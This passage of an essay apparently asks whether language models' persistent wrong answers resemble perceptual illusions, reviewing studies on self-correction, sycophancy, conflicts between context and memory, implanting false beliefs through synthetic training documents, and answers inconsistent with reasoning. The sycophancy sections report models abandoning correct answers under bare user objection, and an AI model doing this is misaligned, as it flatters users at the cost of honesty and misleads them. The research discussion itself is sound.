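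That would be an early wrong answer that reasoning can sometimes correct, but the evidence is thin. At the start of the reply, the oracle's output was "walk" in only 6 of the 16 runs that ended in "walk". Its output was also still "walk" immediately before the model recommended driving, which is odd because any change in the answer should have happened by then. Perhaps the oracle was detecting the obvious reply to the question and not the model's decision.

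When the wrong answer persisted, the reasoning may not have contradicted it. In the run that Jo describes in detail, the model compared the weather and the effort involved and mentioned once that the car might already be parked near the car wash. It never worked out where the car was, so its reasoning produced no correct result that could contradict its first impression.

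## Can contrary argument overturn a model's answer?

Qwen3-8B kept recommending a walk to the car wash, but its reasoning never included the objection that the car would still be at home. An answer can look impenetrable simply because nobody has argued against it. A proper test needs an argument for the other side, which can come from the model when it rechecks its answer unprompted, from a user who objects, or from a document in the prompt.

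### The second look

In 2023, the evidence from asking models to recheck their answers suggested that those answers resist correction by the models' own reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that rechecking sometimes made their answers worse.

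Reasoning models often recheck their work without prompting, but they rarely change their answer when they do. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models and marked every point where a solution reached a possible final answer. More than 90% of the rechecks after the first possible answer confirmed that answer. In most cases, fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The rechecks made up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

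These figures don't measure how often a model corrects its mistakes, because they include rechecks of right answers, which should confirm those answers. They also leave out any doubts that the model resolved before it first reached an answer. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) looked only at failures. DeepSeek-R1's checks after answering rescued only five failed answers, and all five needed only a change of format. But when the researchers cut solutions off after the first wrong answer and prompted for the cause of the failure and a different strategy, the model could correct answers it had failed to correct before. At least some of these answers were open to criticism that the model hadn't produced unprompted.

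Models do better with mistakes that someone else has planted. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into the chains of thought of several open models. The models often recovered, sometimes pointing out the error and sometimes not mentioning it, and even models without special training in long reasoning could do this. A planted error is probably easier to correct than a natural one. The model wouldn't have made it unaided, so it is likely to get the right result when it recalculates, whereas whatever caused its own mistake may cause it again.

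Whether a model *points out* an error depends heavily on where the error seems to come from. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted claims such as "5 × 16 = 96" in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check that reasoning. Llama-3.3-70B flagged none of 30 such errors. When the researchers repeated the same claims, labelled as entries from the system's memory, it flagged 26 of the 30. In ten of twelve combinations of model and task, the most effective outside label raised the share of errors flagged by 23 to 93 percentage points. Repeating a claim also singles it out, which could itself raise the rate. In the one setting where the researchers tested this separately, marking off the repeated claim without a label produced part of the gain.

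But Chen and colleagues found that models often worked out the right value without flagging the error, as in the triangle problem with the wrong hypotenuse. Relabelling the claim therefore led models to flag more errors but didn't make their final answers more accurate.

A model can also change its answer through further processing, without any written argument. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that reasons in its activations instead of in text. In 32% of cases, it favoured one answer for at least three steps and then switched to another. The abandoned answer was usually the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, and 52% of the switches ended at the right answer. These results don't show whether a written argument could also have changed the early answer.

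### When a user objects

Models change their answers far more often when a user objects than when they take a second look on their own. *Sycophancy* is the usual name for a model's tendency to go along with what the user seems to think. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Laban and colleagues in which models reversed about 46% of their answers after the user asked "are you sure?", and accuracy fell by an average of 17%. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the same question changed only 4% to 11% of answers, but 15% to 34% changed when the user insisted on something false. Even o3 gave in to false claims in 18% of trials. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), writing out reasoning first made some models less likely to give way to a challenge and barely affected others, though o3-mini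 was nearly immune to challenges.

Most of these studies count right answers that turned wrong, but what happens to wrong answers matters more for the comparison with illusions. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested 81 factual questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly twice. Repeating the question more times fixed two of the errors, and starting a new chat fixed none. Telling the model the correct answer fixed between 75% and 95%, depending on the wording. In two further rounds with four models, every follow-up that left out the correct answer fixed fewer than 15% of such errors. Saying only "I think that's wrong" made both right and wrong answers unstable, but did not shift wrong ones towards the correct answer.

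The models keep these errors when questioned, but correct them when the user states the answer. The Müller-Lyer illusion persists in both cases. But the models may have changed only what they said, just as a viewer can say the lines are equal while still seeing them as unequal. On two of the test sets, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3-8B copied the user's wording exactly in 70% to 91% of their corrected answers. They also often switched to a plausible wrong answer when the user stated one. Tran's follow-ups gave the models no reason to prefer the correct answer, so the corrections show only that the models would repeat it.

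### Too attached and too easily moved

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why models can seem to hold firmly to their answers in one conversation and give them up easily in the next. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak, and measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options. In a second prompt, they gave it the chance to change its answer.

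The second prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also said that an adviser, described as another language model, agreed or disagreed with that answer, or it hid the adviser's answer. The adviser's stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The researchers invented the adviser and its advice. These variations produced 36 conditions, each with the same 2,000 questions.

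Overall, Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the answer was visible to it and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When the answer was visible and Gemma received no advice, it never changed its answer. When it received opposing advice, it changed its answer in 39.2% of cases with the answer visible and 85.0% with it hidden. Showing Gemma its answer therefore made it more likely to keep that answer, but opposing advice still often changed it.

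To judge whether it gave in *too* readily, Kumaran and colleagues compared it with an ideal reasoner that follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. If p is the confidence in the first answer and a is the adviser's accuracy, opposing advice should change the confidence to

p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a)

If a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%, so the first answer is still more likely to be right. In general, an ideal reasoner switches only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. But when its answer was hidden, Gemma tended to switch after a 70% adviser disagreed unless its confidence was above about 96%. When the adviser's accuracy was 50%, which the prompt described as random chance, Gemma tended to switch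 unless its confidence was above 77%. On average, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while agreeing advice moved it about 1.1 times as far as it should have.

Gemma switched more often when the advice's stated accuracy was higher, so good reasons had some influence on its answers. But disagreement that contained no information also influenced them.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model was merely copying the answer it could see. They asked which of two numbers was even and displayed the wrong choice as the model's own earlier answer. The model changed that answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when the displayed answer was really its own, so it was still processing the question. GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when they could see them. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026)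 reports a related bias in six open models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answer than in the identical answer from a user.

Unlike an illusion, this kind of stubbornness depended in good part on the prompt, since hiding one line of text weakened it considerably. The person with the pressed eye, by contrast, keeps seeing the glow on the left without any reminder.

### Documents that contradict what the model has learnt

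Suppose a model has learnt that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and the prompt includes a passage that places it in Rome. Researchers call this a context-memory conflict. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares earlier experiments whose results seem to conflict on whether models follow the passage or their memory. In a 2021 study that used existing passages with the names swapped, models kept the learnt answer 47% of the time. In a 2024 study with fluent passages written to support the false answer, they followed the passage 96% of the time. In a third study, with 50 to 100 passages in the prompt, models fell back on memory in fewer than 3.6% of cases.

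A well-written document, or enough documents, can therefore usually overturn a model's learnt answer. This does not mean that the model should give way. The same paper cites a test in which GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt also contained a plausible passage that contradicted that knowledge.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a passage in the prompt was least likely to override a model's memory on facts that change over time or that people dispute. One would expect the opposite, since these are the facts on which a model's memory should be trusted least.

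Retrieved sentences that contained the answer repaired 67% to 76% of the persistent errors Tran studied, while sentences without it repaired at most 12%. A sentence that contains the answer usually also gives evidence for it, so we can't tell from this result whether the model read the evidence or copied the answer.

Attention heads are components of a model that carry information from one token to another. Earlier work found that when the prompt conflicts with the model's memory, some heads favour the prompt and others favour memory. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes experiments by Li and colleagues in which heads switched roles when the degree of conflict changed only slightly. A fixed division might have sealed learnt answers off from the prompt, much as Fodor thought vision was sealed off from belief.

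### Good arguments, bad arguments and bare disagreement

A model that changes its answer after any objection is not responding to reasons. If a model does respond to reasons, good arguments should change its answer more often than bad ones, and bad arguments should change it little more often than an objection with no argument.

Counting how often a model changes its answer can't show whether contrary argument overturned it. *FIGS* (2026) applied an existing measure of sycophancy to 55 conversations in which the user brought valid new evidence. By that measure, the model changed sides in 25 of them, but FIGS's own judge found no fault with 14 of those.

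Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured the two kinds of change separately. When a model was right, they named a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. When it was wrong, they gave it a reference note that supported the right answer, or put the same note forward as the user's opinion. The averages over four sets of questions were:

| Model | Right answers lost to a bare objection | Wrong answers corrected by a note | Wrong answers corrected by the same note as the user's opinion |
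|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Both Llama models abandoned right answers after a bare objection more often than they corrected wrong ones when given evidence. Qwen3-8B did distinguish evidence from bare objections, correcting wrong answers three times as often as it abandoned right ones. However, the two columns cover different questions, and the ones a model gets wrong are probably harder.

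Correction rates were lowest on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A note corrected only 7% to 17% of the wrong answers there, although naming a wrong answer overturned 23% to 52% of the right ones. These misconceptions are the closest thing to impenetrability in Ma and colleagues' results, but the notes came from retrieved Wikipedia pages and may not always have addressed the misconception directly.

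A model can change its answer because others agree on a different one, even if they give no argument. In Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, four small models saw answers from six simulated colleagues who gave no reasons. When all six gave the same wrong answer, models abandoned right answers in 62.9% of cases, compared with 15.6% when the colleagues were divided. When all six were right, the rate at which models corrected their errors rose from 32.7% to 51.5%. The models differed widely. Qwen2.5-7B followed unanimous colleagues more than 95% of the time, whether they were right or wrong, while Gemma-2-9B changed few of its answers in either direction.

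Models also abandon correct answers when given arguments for wrong ones. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) had models write arguments for wrong options, then presented these arguments in a new conversation after the model had answered correctly. The model was told only that this reasoning supported another choice. With extended reasoning switched off, Qwen3.5-35B abandoned 17.5% of its right answers, GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 97.3%. One-sentence arguments worked about as well on average as ten-sentence ones, though longer arguments were noticeably more effective against two of the smaller models. Telling a model that it had written the argument itself, which is no reason to believe the conclusion, raised the rate by a further 7 points on average.

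An argument can still make a suggestion more persuasive. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), wrong suggestions cut performance by 34% when they came with a justification written by a model, and by 11% and 7% when they were presented in two other ways. Kim and Khashabi (2025) found in *Challenging the Evaluator* that detailed reasoning made an objection more persuasive even when its conclusion was false.

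Kim and Khashabi also found that models were more likely to accept the rival answer when a user raised it as an objection than when they were asked to judge it side by side with their own. A casual "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" swayed them more than a formal critique. So part of the change in such conversations is a response to the situation, as it was for the volunteers with backpacks.

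The best evidence that reasons can change a model's answer comes from arithmetic. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) gave six models a short program that updates two counters over many rounds, and asked whether one counter would end above a certain value. The user then objected without offering any calculation, and the researchers compared the replies with those in the same conversation without the objection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually reworked the problem after an objection. It wrote out new working in 15% of replies when nobody objected, and in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite objections. Between 85% and 94% of those replies reached the right answer.

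Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved quite differently in similar conversations. When the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, 98% of its replies without visible working changed sides. It gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by about 16 points, whereas Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often, by 51 points. A simple count of changed answers would miss this difference and class both models as pliable. Sonnet 4.6's objector supplied no argument. The model generated the argument itself and changed its answer to match, which it couldn't have done if the answer were impenetrable.

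Huang and Zhang also replaced Sonnet 4.6's earlier answer with a full calculation, either correct or with a mistake in one round. When the user disputed the result using one wording, the model corrected the faulty calculation in 57% of replies and abandoned the correct one in only 6%. With the other wording, the figures were 38% and 4%. So the model could often tell a good argument from a bad one, but it corrected the wrong answer less often when the faulty calculation accompanied it than when the answer was stated alone.

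The results on their other set of questions, short moral dilemmas, show how much this depends on the task and the model. Sonnet 5 judged cleaning an open wound with water acceptable in all 21 trials, but switched to "wrong" after the user stated the opposite opinion. Such changes were several times more common on dilemmas where a model's judgments were already divided. Claude Opus 5's answers hardly changed on any of the dilemmas. Because the dilemmas have no agreed right answer, this steadiness could reflect good judgment or an inability to take opposing views into account.

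Discussion can also do more good than harm overall. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, ran 6,925 debates in which three copies of one model answered a question and then discussed it. Discussion changed the majority answer from wrong to right in 804 debates and from right to wrong in 251. In a follow-up with reasoning models, debating produced more correct answers than revising privately. This is a little surprising, because copies have the same training and tend to make similar mistakes.

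### What training changes

Argument changes a model's answer within one conversation, but the next user may get the old answer again. Training can make a change last, but it doesn't necessarily make the model better at noticing its errors. Kang and colleagues trained two models on solutions that contained either one candidate answer or six. The six-answer solutions included much more rechecking, and models trained on them scored 4.05 points higher on average. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and the rechecks that followed added only 0.3.

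Training a model to resist pressure can also make it less responsive to evidence. Ma and colleagues trained their four models to keep correct answers under pressure. Three of them gave in less often on all four sets of questions, but in nine of those twelve cases they also became less responsive to evidence in at least one of the two ways it was presented. On a fact-checking test, the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B gave in fell by 33 points, and the rate at which a reference note corrected it fell by 54. Qwen3-8B, which had resisted pressure well before the training, gave in more often afterward. The researchers found that many of the same components inside the models drove both giving in to pressure and accepting correction from evidence, which may be why it is hard to suppress one and keep the other.

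None of this training aimed to correct a particular false belief. Researchers can try to do that by editing selected weights or by training the model on new documents. Either method might teach the model a new sentence without changing much else. For example, a model retrained to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome might still recommend it to someone spending a weekend in Paris.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, proposed three tests of how deeply a model has taken in such a fact. The fact should affect the model's answers to related questions, including estimates several logical steps away. It should survive direct challenge and the model's own scrutiny. A probe should find it represented in much the same way as facts the model learnt normally. Stating the fact in the prompt did not produce this depth, and neither did editing the weights. Training the model on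 many documents that a language model had written to be consistent with the fact often did.

Slocum and colleagues showed that training can produce an answer that withstands argument, including an answer the researchers chose themselves. They were implanting facts, so they didn't test whether retraining can correct errors that argument has failed to shift. If new documents can instil such an answer, they can probably replace one too, but a direct test would have to start with errors like Tran's 81 and check the related questions after retraining. Implanted facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained brittle, and the probes could tell them apart from what the model had learnt before.

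## Does Helmholtz's explanation apply to a language model?

Training can give a model an answer that withstands argument, and Helmholtz thought people acquire their illusions in a similar way. He explained a persistent appearance as the conclusion of an inference from forgotten experiences. It is fairly easy to describe a model's answer in the same form. Suppose Jo is right that Qwen3-8B defaults to walking, and so recommends a walk to the car wash:

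1. In the training text, questions about very short trips usually end in advice to walk.
2. This question is about a very short trip.
3. So the answer is to walk.

The model's weights hold the effect of the past cases, the prompt supplies the new case, and the model answers without writing out the steps of the inference. In Helmholtz's example, adults know what words mean but not where they learnt them. Similarly, a model may be able to recite a famous passage from its training, but it can't look up which sentences about short trips made it favour walking. In *The Algorithmic Unconscious*, Boisnard (2026) uses the title phrase for the mechanisms in a model that neither the model nor its users can examine.

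Helmholtz's contrast between fast perception and slow conscious reasoning doesn't fit a language model well. A model produces each token of both its reasoning and its answer in a single quick forward pass. If one pass counts as an unconscious inference, the chain of thought is a long series of them, and speed can't explain why the answer would resist the reasoning.

### Does inference require consciousness?

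Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue in *Inferential Transitions* (2017) that an inference doesn't have to be conscious, as Helmholtz's critics had claimed it must be. In one of their examples, a person absorbed in a book doesn't consciously notice the front door opening, but a moment later believes that their roommate is home. The landlord opens that door more often than the roommate does, but he is out of the country. Habit alone would have led the person to think of the landlord, so they seem to have combined the fact that the door opened with the fact that the landlord is away, without being aware of it.

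They also cite an experiment in which people read a sentence of the form "If p then q" for 2.5 seconds. Then p appeared for 50 milliseconds, too briefly for them to notice, and this made q come to mind more easily. Flashing q did not make p come to mind more easily, although the sentence had mentioned both. People had followed the logic of the sentence, which runs only from p to q.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call such a step a bare inferential transition. A step from thought A to thought B is one if it meets three conditions:

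- Both thoughts have parts arranged in a structure, as a sentence does.
- The system has a built-in rule that leads from thoughts with A's structure to thoughts with B's, whatever they are about.
- Nothing else intervenes to cause the step.

Going from "Bertha is a brown cow" to "Bertha is a cow" counts as inference under this definition, because the same rule leads from "a red car" to "a car". The definition doesn't require consciousness. Other philosophers require more. For instance, *Metacognition of inferential transitions*, a paper on what reasoning adds to a causal chain, proposes that a person who infers also feels that the conclusion follows.

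On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, inferences, unlike associations, respond to reasons. People who learned that bananas were really red, and that an elaborate prank had fooled them, would stop inferring that something is yellow from its being a banana. Mandelbaum's example of an association is a person who ate lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, and vomited. Learning that the fish had poison on it doesn't stop the smell from making them feel sick. The association fades only if they smell the dish many times without getting sick.

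This account supports Helmholtz's claim that inference can be unconscious, but not his claim that perception is inference. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that early perception follows rules that aren't logical, so it isn't genuine inference. An appearance that no reason can change also looks more like the reaction to lutefisk than an inference. By this standard, the less a model's answer changes in response to reasons, the weaker the case for calling it an inference.

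### Do models only associate?

In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) apply this test to language models and conclude that if models think, they probably only associate. They consider each way of changing what a model does. Training it on more text resembles getting over an aversion to lutefisk. A toy model that has seen only the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will follow "sleep" with "furiously" until it has seen enough text in which other words follow "sleep". Training on human ratings resembles conditioning an animal with rewards and punishments.

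Conversation is the obvious way to give a model reasons to change its answer. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that a model can work out that 4 gives 9 after being shown that 1 gives 3, 2 gives 5 and 3 gives 7, and that this doesn't look much like association. But they argue that nobody acts for a reason without believing it. If a model has beliefs, they are in its weights, and conversation doesn't change the weights. So nothing a user writes can become the model's own reason.

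The claim that beliefs must be in the weights is doubtful. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) treats belief as a matter of how a system functions, and holds that a model's beliefs change easily with context. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 reworked a problem after an objection and changed its answer to match, the new working functioned as a reason, although the weights stayed the same. Even if Gottlieb and colleagues are right, their conclusion applies to every step a model takes, so it can't explain why correct reasoning changes some answers and not others.

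Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, denies that models reason at all. In his view, a model's next-token probabilities only reflect the statistics of its training text. A system that reasoned logically would be unaffected by irrelevant changes of wording. If x is a text and x′ restates it without changing its logic, the probabilities after each should differ by no more than a small amount ε:

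distance(P(· | x), P(· | x′)) ≤ ε

Training doesn't enforce this, and Højer cites models that fail such tests. These failures are weak evidence that no model reasons, because they date from 2024 and 2025 and because people also change their decisions when only the wording changes. Højer prefers to call what models do "inference", in the statistical sense of generalizing from a sample. This is close to what Helmholtz meant by the word, since he thought people usually go from past cases to a new one without forming a rule. Højer's view therefore counts against calling the chain of thought "reasoning", but not against calling a model's quick answer an unconscious inference.

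### What would count as an appearance in a model?

A person who sees the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal can still say that they are equal. A model's persistent answer is what it says, so it looks more like a false belief than an illusion. The best reply to this objection is that a model may have an internal estimate that differs from what it asserts.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a clear example of such a difference. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 sets of premises, each with a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The model answered yes every time, though the conclusion followed in exactly half of the sets. A probe on its activations still separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.96.

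The researchers then looked for where the model lost this information. Its preference for "yes" over "no" also separated the two groups well, with an AUC of 0.89, so most of the information had reached the output. But the preference was positive in all 1,200 cases, so the model always answered yes. Subtracting one fixed number from the preference raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples had nearly the same effect, mainly because they lowered the preference, and letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90%.

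So the model's assertion did differ from its internal estimate, but examples and reasoning in the text corrected it. The difference also shrinks in larger models. In an 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than that of the model's preference.

The difference may be larger for common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared probes with measures based on a model's output, such as the probability it assigns to its answer being true. On TruthfulQA, the output measures were close to chance at detecting errors, with AUCs of 0.44 to 0.64, while probes reached 0.80 to 0.94. On ordinary questions, the two did about equally well. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, TruthfulQA was also the dataset on which reference notes corrected the fewest wrong answers. But a probe can detect errors without detecting a belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What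 They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

Even if these probes do read an internal estimate, that estimate is right while the model's statement is wrong. This is the reverse of the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a viewer can correctly say that the lines are equal but still see them as unequal. A model would be more like the viewer if it gave the right answer after reasoning while its activations still favoured the wrong one. To find an illusion in a model, researchers should therefore look at answers that reasoning has corrected as well as those it hasn't. Qwen3-8B's rare recommendations to drive may be an example, since Jo's activation oracle usually still gave "walk" just before them, but that evidence was thin.

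One could also reply that appearances sometimes do affect what people believe. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, discuss someone on a glass skywalk who has seen the inspection results and knows of many safe crossings, but steps back because the glass looks as if it will give way. She might say, "The skywalk is safe, but I do not believe it is." Unlike an astronomer watching a sunset, she hasn't let the evidence settle what she believes. A model that contradicts its own reasoning resembles her more than the astronomer, although she notices the conflict and Claude Sonnet 4 gave no sign of doing so.

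### The same network, reading its own words

A ruler measurement comes from outside the visual system that makes the lines look unequal, but in a model, the same network produces both the reasoning and the answer. This is a problem for an explanation like Fodor's, which requires one system to have no access to information in another.

A network can have specialized parts, as a brain does. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that modularity appears in models as well as in people. But specialized parts needn't be encapsulated, because a part that specialized in arithmetic could still use everything in the prompt. The objection is less serious for Helmholtz's explanation, because he thought perception and conscious reasoning worked in the same way.

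It is harder to explain how reasoning that the model reads as input could fail to affect its answer. The forward pass that produces the answer has access to the written steps, and they can change the answer. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted a sentence into a small model's reasoning at 90 points where it had already reached the right answer. The sentence announced an error and gave a wrong answer. When the model had to answer immediately, it gave the inserted answer 64% of the time. When it could continue reasoning, it gave the inserted answer only 5% of the time and was right 94% of the time, about as often as without the insertion.

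Reasoning can also correct wrong answers that seem settled. *VERS* (2026) asked a model for its current answer after each paragraph of its reasoning and considered the answer settled once it had stayed the same four times in a row. Stopping at that point gave an accuracy of 39.5%, almost 14 percentage points lower than letting the model continue.

The best reply is that information can reach a process without influencing its result. In LLaVA-OneVision, a probe could detect a puma's fifth leg in the last layer, but the model still answered "four". Reasons could likewise reach the process that produces an answer without changing the answer. But researchers would have to show this separately for each kind of answer, because no known structure in a model blocks reasons in general.

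Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, calls models cognitively impenetrable because no prompt changes their weights. Only something like retraining would count as penetration. By this definition, a model that drops a wrong answer at the first good objection is still impenetrable. The weights correspond to the past experiences in Helmholtz's major premise, and arguing with a person doesn't change those either. But in Helmholtz's pressed-eye example the conclusion also stays fixed, whereas a model's answer may change.

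Dalla Riva also proves that if a model made exactly the same predictions after "the car is at home" as after "the car is at the car wash", whatever else the prompt contained, no argument or chain of thought could make it treat the two differently. Only changing its weights could. Dalla Riva notes that testing a finite number of prompts generally can't establish that a large model's predictions always match in this way, so it is hard to know whether any particular error is of this kind.

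### Other explanations of persistence

An answer may persist because the same faulty knowledge produces both the answer and the reasoning. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 models worked on tasks from a graduate economics exam, some with an irrelevant passage added. The passage damaged the substance of their reasoning but not its form. If a shared fault explains persistence, correcting the reasoning should correct the answer. A different model may also succeed where repeated attempts by the original model fail, which encapsulation gives no reason to expect.

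Shen and Yao give a formula for when repeated attempts help. Let p be the average accuracy of a group of voters, and κ the share of their wrong votes that goes to the most popular wrong answer. The correct answer's expected lead is

Δ = p − κ(1 − p)

If a model is right 40% of the time and 90% of its errors are the same wrong answer, Δ is 0.40 − 0.54, or −0.14, and taking more votes from that model makes the wrong answer more likely to win. If a group of different models has the same accuracy but only half of its errors are the same wrong answer, Δ is 0.40 − 0.30, or +0.10, and taking more votes from the group makes the right answer more likely to win.

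Another explanation is that the prompt resembles a familiar question and the model gives the familiar answer. *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose* (2026) reports that models can complete proverbs but have trouble detecting when the right ending isn't among the options. If familiarity is the cause, rewording the question without changing its logic should remove the error. That result wouldn't rule out encapsulation, because the Müller-Lyer illusion also disappears without the fins. A second test would keep the familiar wording and check whether correct reasoning can overcome it.

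Training may also have rewarded the final answer whether or not it agreed with the reasoning steps. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a model that correctly wrote that a bell "rings three times" and then answered two. *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (2025) explains that bad reasoning on a multiple-choice question can reach the right option by luck and then earn the same reward as good reasoning.

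Mismatches do increase under such training, at least in models that handle images or video. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), the share of answers inconsistent with the model's reasoning rose from 6% at step 60 of training to 19% at step 140. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) found a similar decline in consistency. The researchers reversed it by giving the model its earlier reasoning with the answer options in a new order, and a higher reward if it chose the same correct answer again. Accuracy was also about two percentage points higher than with ordinary training.

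Not all of these mismatches look like illusions. *CLARity* (2025) distinguishes models that reject every option but choose one anyway, models that find several options plausible but give only some of them, and models that conclude one thing and answer another. Only the last kind resembles Claude Sonnet 4's errors on the logic problems.

Rewarding only the answer doesn't always have this effect. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a task in which a model has to follow a chain of links to its end, which it can't find in a single step. With the right training data, rewarding the final answer is enough to make the model work step by step. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that right answers with invalid working, or the reverse, are extremely rare in open-ended mathematics problems, because a lucky guess is unlikely. If the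 reward causes the mismatches, they should be more common in models trained on questions that are easy to guess, which encapsulation doesn't predict.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

One experiment could test all four explanations. It would use questions that a model nearly always gets wrong in the same way, with or without reasoning, such as the car wash question. The researchers would vary three things:

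- **Working:** The model either writes its own or continues from correct working that stops just before the answer. For example, the car is at home, the car wash can clean it only if it is there, and walking would leave it at home.
- **Wording:** The question is either the original or a less familiar one with the same logic, such as whether to walk or row to a boatyard 100 metres away to have the boat's hull cleaned.
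- **Training:** One copy of the model gets further training that rewards only right answers. Another gets the same amount of training on the same questions, but also earns a reward when its answer agrees with its steps. None of these questions is about travel or cleaning.

The supplied working must not state the answer, because the model might copy it. Some versions would also put the car at the car wash already, so that walking is right. If the answer depends on the steps, it should change in these versions. The researchers could also stop the working at successive points and sample several continuations from each to find which step changes the answer. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) describes a similar method, with 16 continuations from each of nine points.

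The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Original question, correct working, answer-only training | New wording, model's own working, answer-only training | Original question, correct working, agreement training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encapsulation | Wrong | No clear prediction | Wrong |
| Shared faulty knowledge | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Familiar question | Sometimes right | Right | Sometimes right |
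| Reward for the answer alone | Wrong | No clear prediction | Right |

The last column distinguishes encapsulation from the effect of the reward. On Helmholtz's account, only new experience of the relevant kind could change the answer, so training on unrelated questions would not. If the model had never learnt to use its reasoning steps, learning to use them on other questions should help on this one too.

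Most errors probably occur because the reasoning and the answer draw on the same faulty knowledge, since Ovalle and colleagues found that a model's reasoning usually supports its wrong answer. Some errors may have more than one cause. For instance, a question's familiar wording may prompt an answer that the model was never trained to check against its reasoning. Either rewording the question or training the model to make its answers agree with its reasoning should remove such an error.

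If an error persisted in every condition, it would be unresponsive to reasons, but the model would still lack anything like the viewer's correct belief. The researchers should therefore also probe the model's activations for answers that the supplied working corrects. If the probe still detected a preference for "walk" in the activations after the model had written "drive", the case would much more closely resemble the illusion, in which lines look unequal to someone who knows they are equal.

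## Do models' explanations say how their answers were reached?

People with a pressed eye can't explain why they see the glow on the left. They can only insist that they do. People explain their choices and opinions much more fluently, but Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that these explanations are often no better informed.

In one of their experiments, set up as a consumer survey in a shop, an interviewer asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have made a difference, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried look.

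People also credit causes that had no effect. In an older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, people had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. After a while Maier casually set one cord swinging, and most people soon thought of making a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even when he pressed them. Maier had first shown some of them a hint he knew was useless, a weight twirling on a cord. All of these people said this hint had helped and the swinging cord had not.

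Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by considering what would plausibly lead to it, not by looking back at how they made it. A stocking's finer knit is a plausible reason to prefer it, but its place on the table isn't. Such an explanation can be correct when the plausible reason is also the real one, as when a driver says she stopped because the light was changing.

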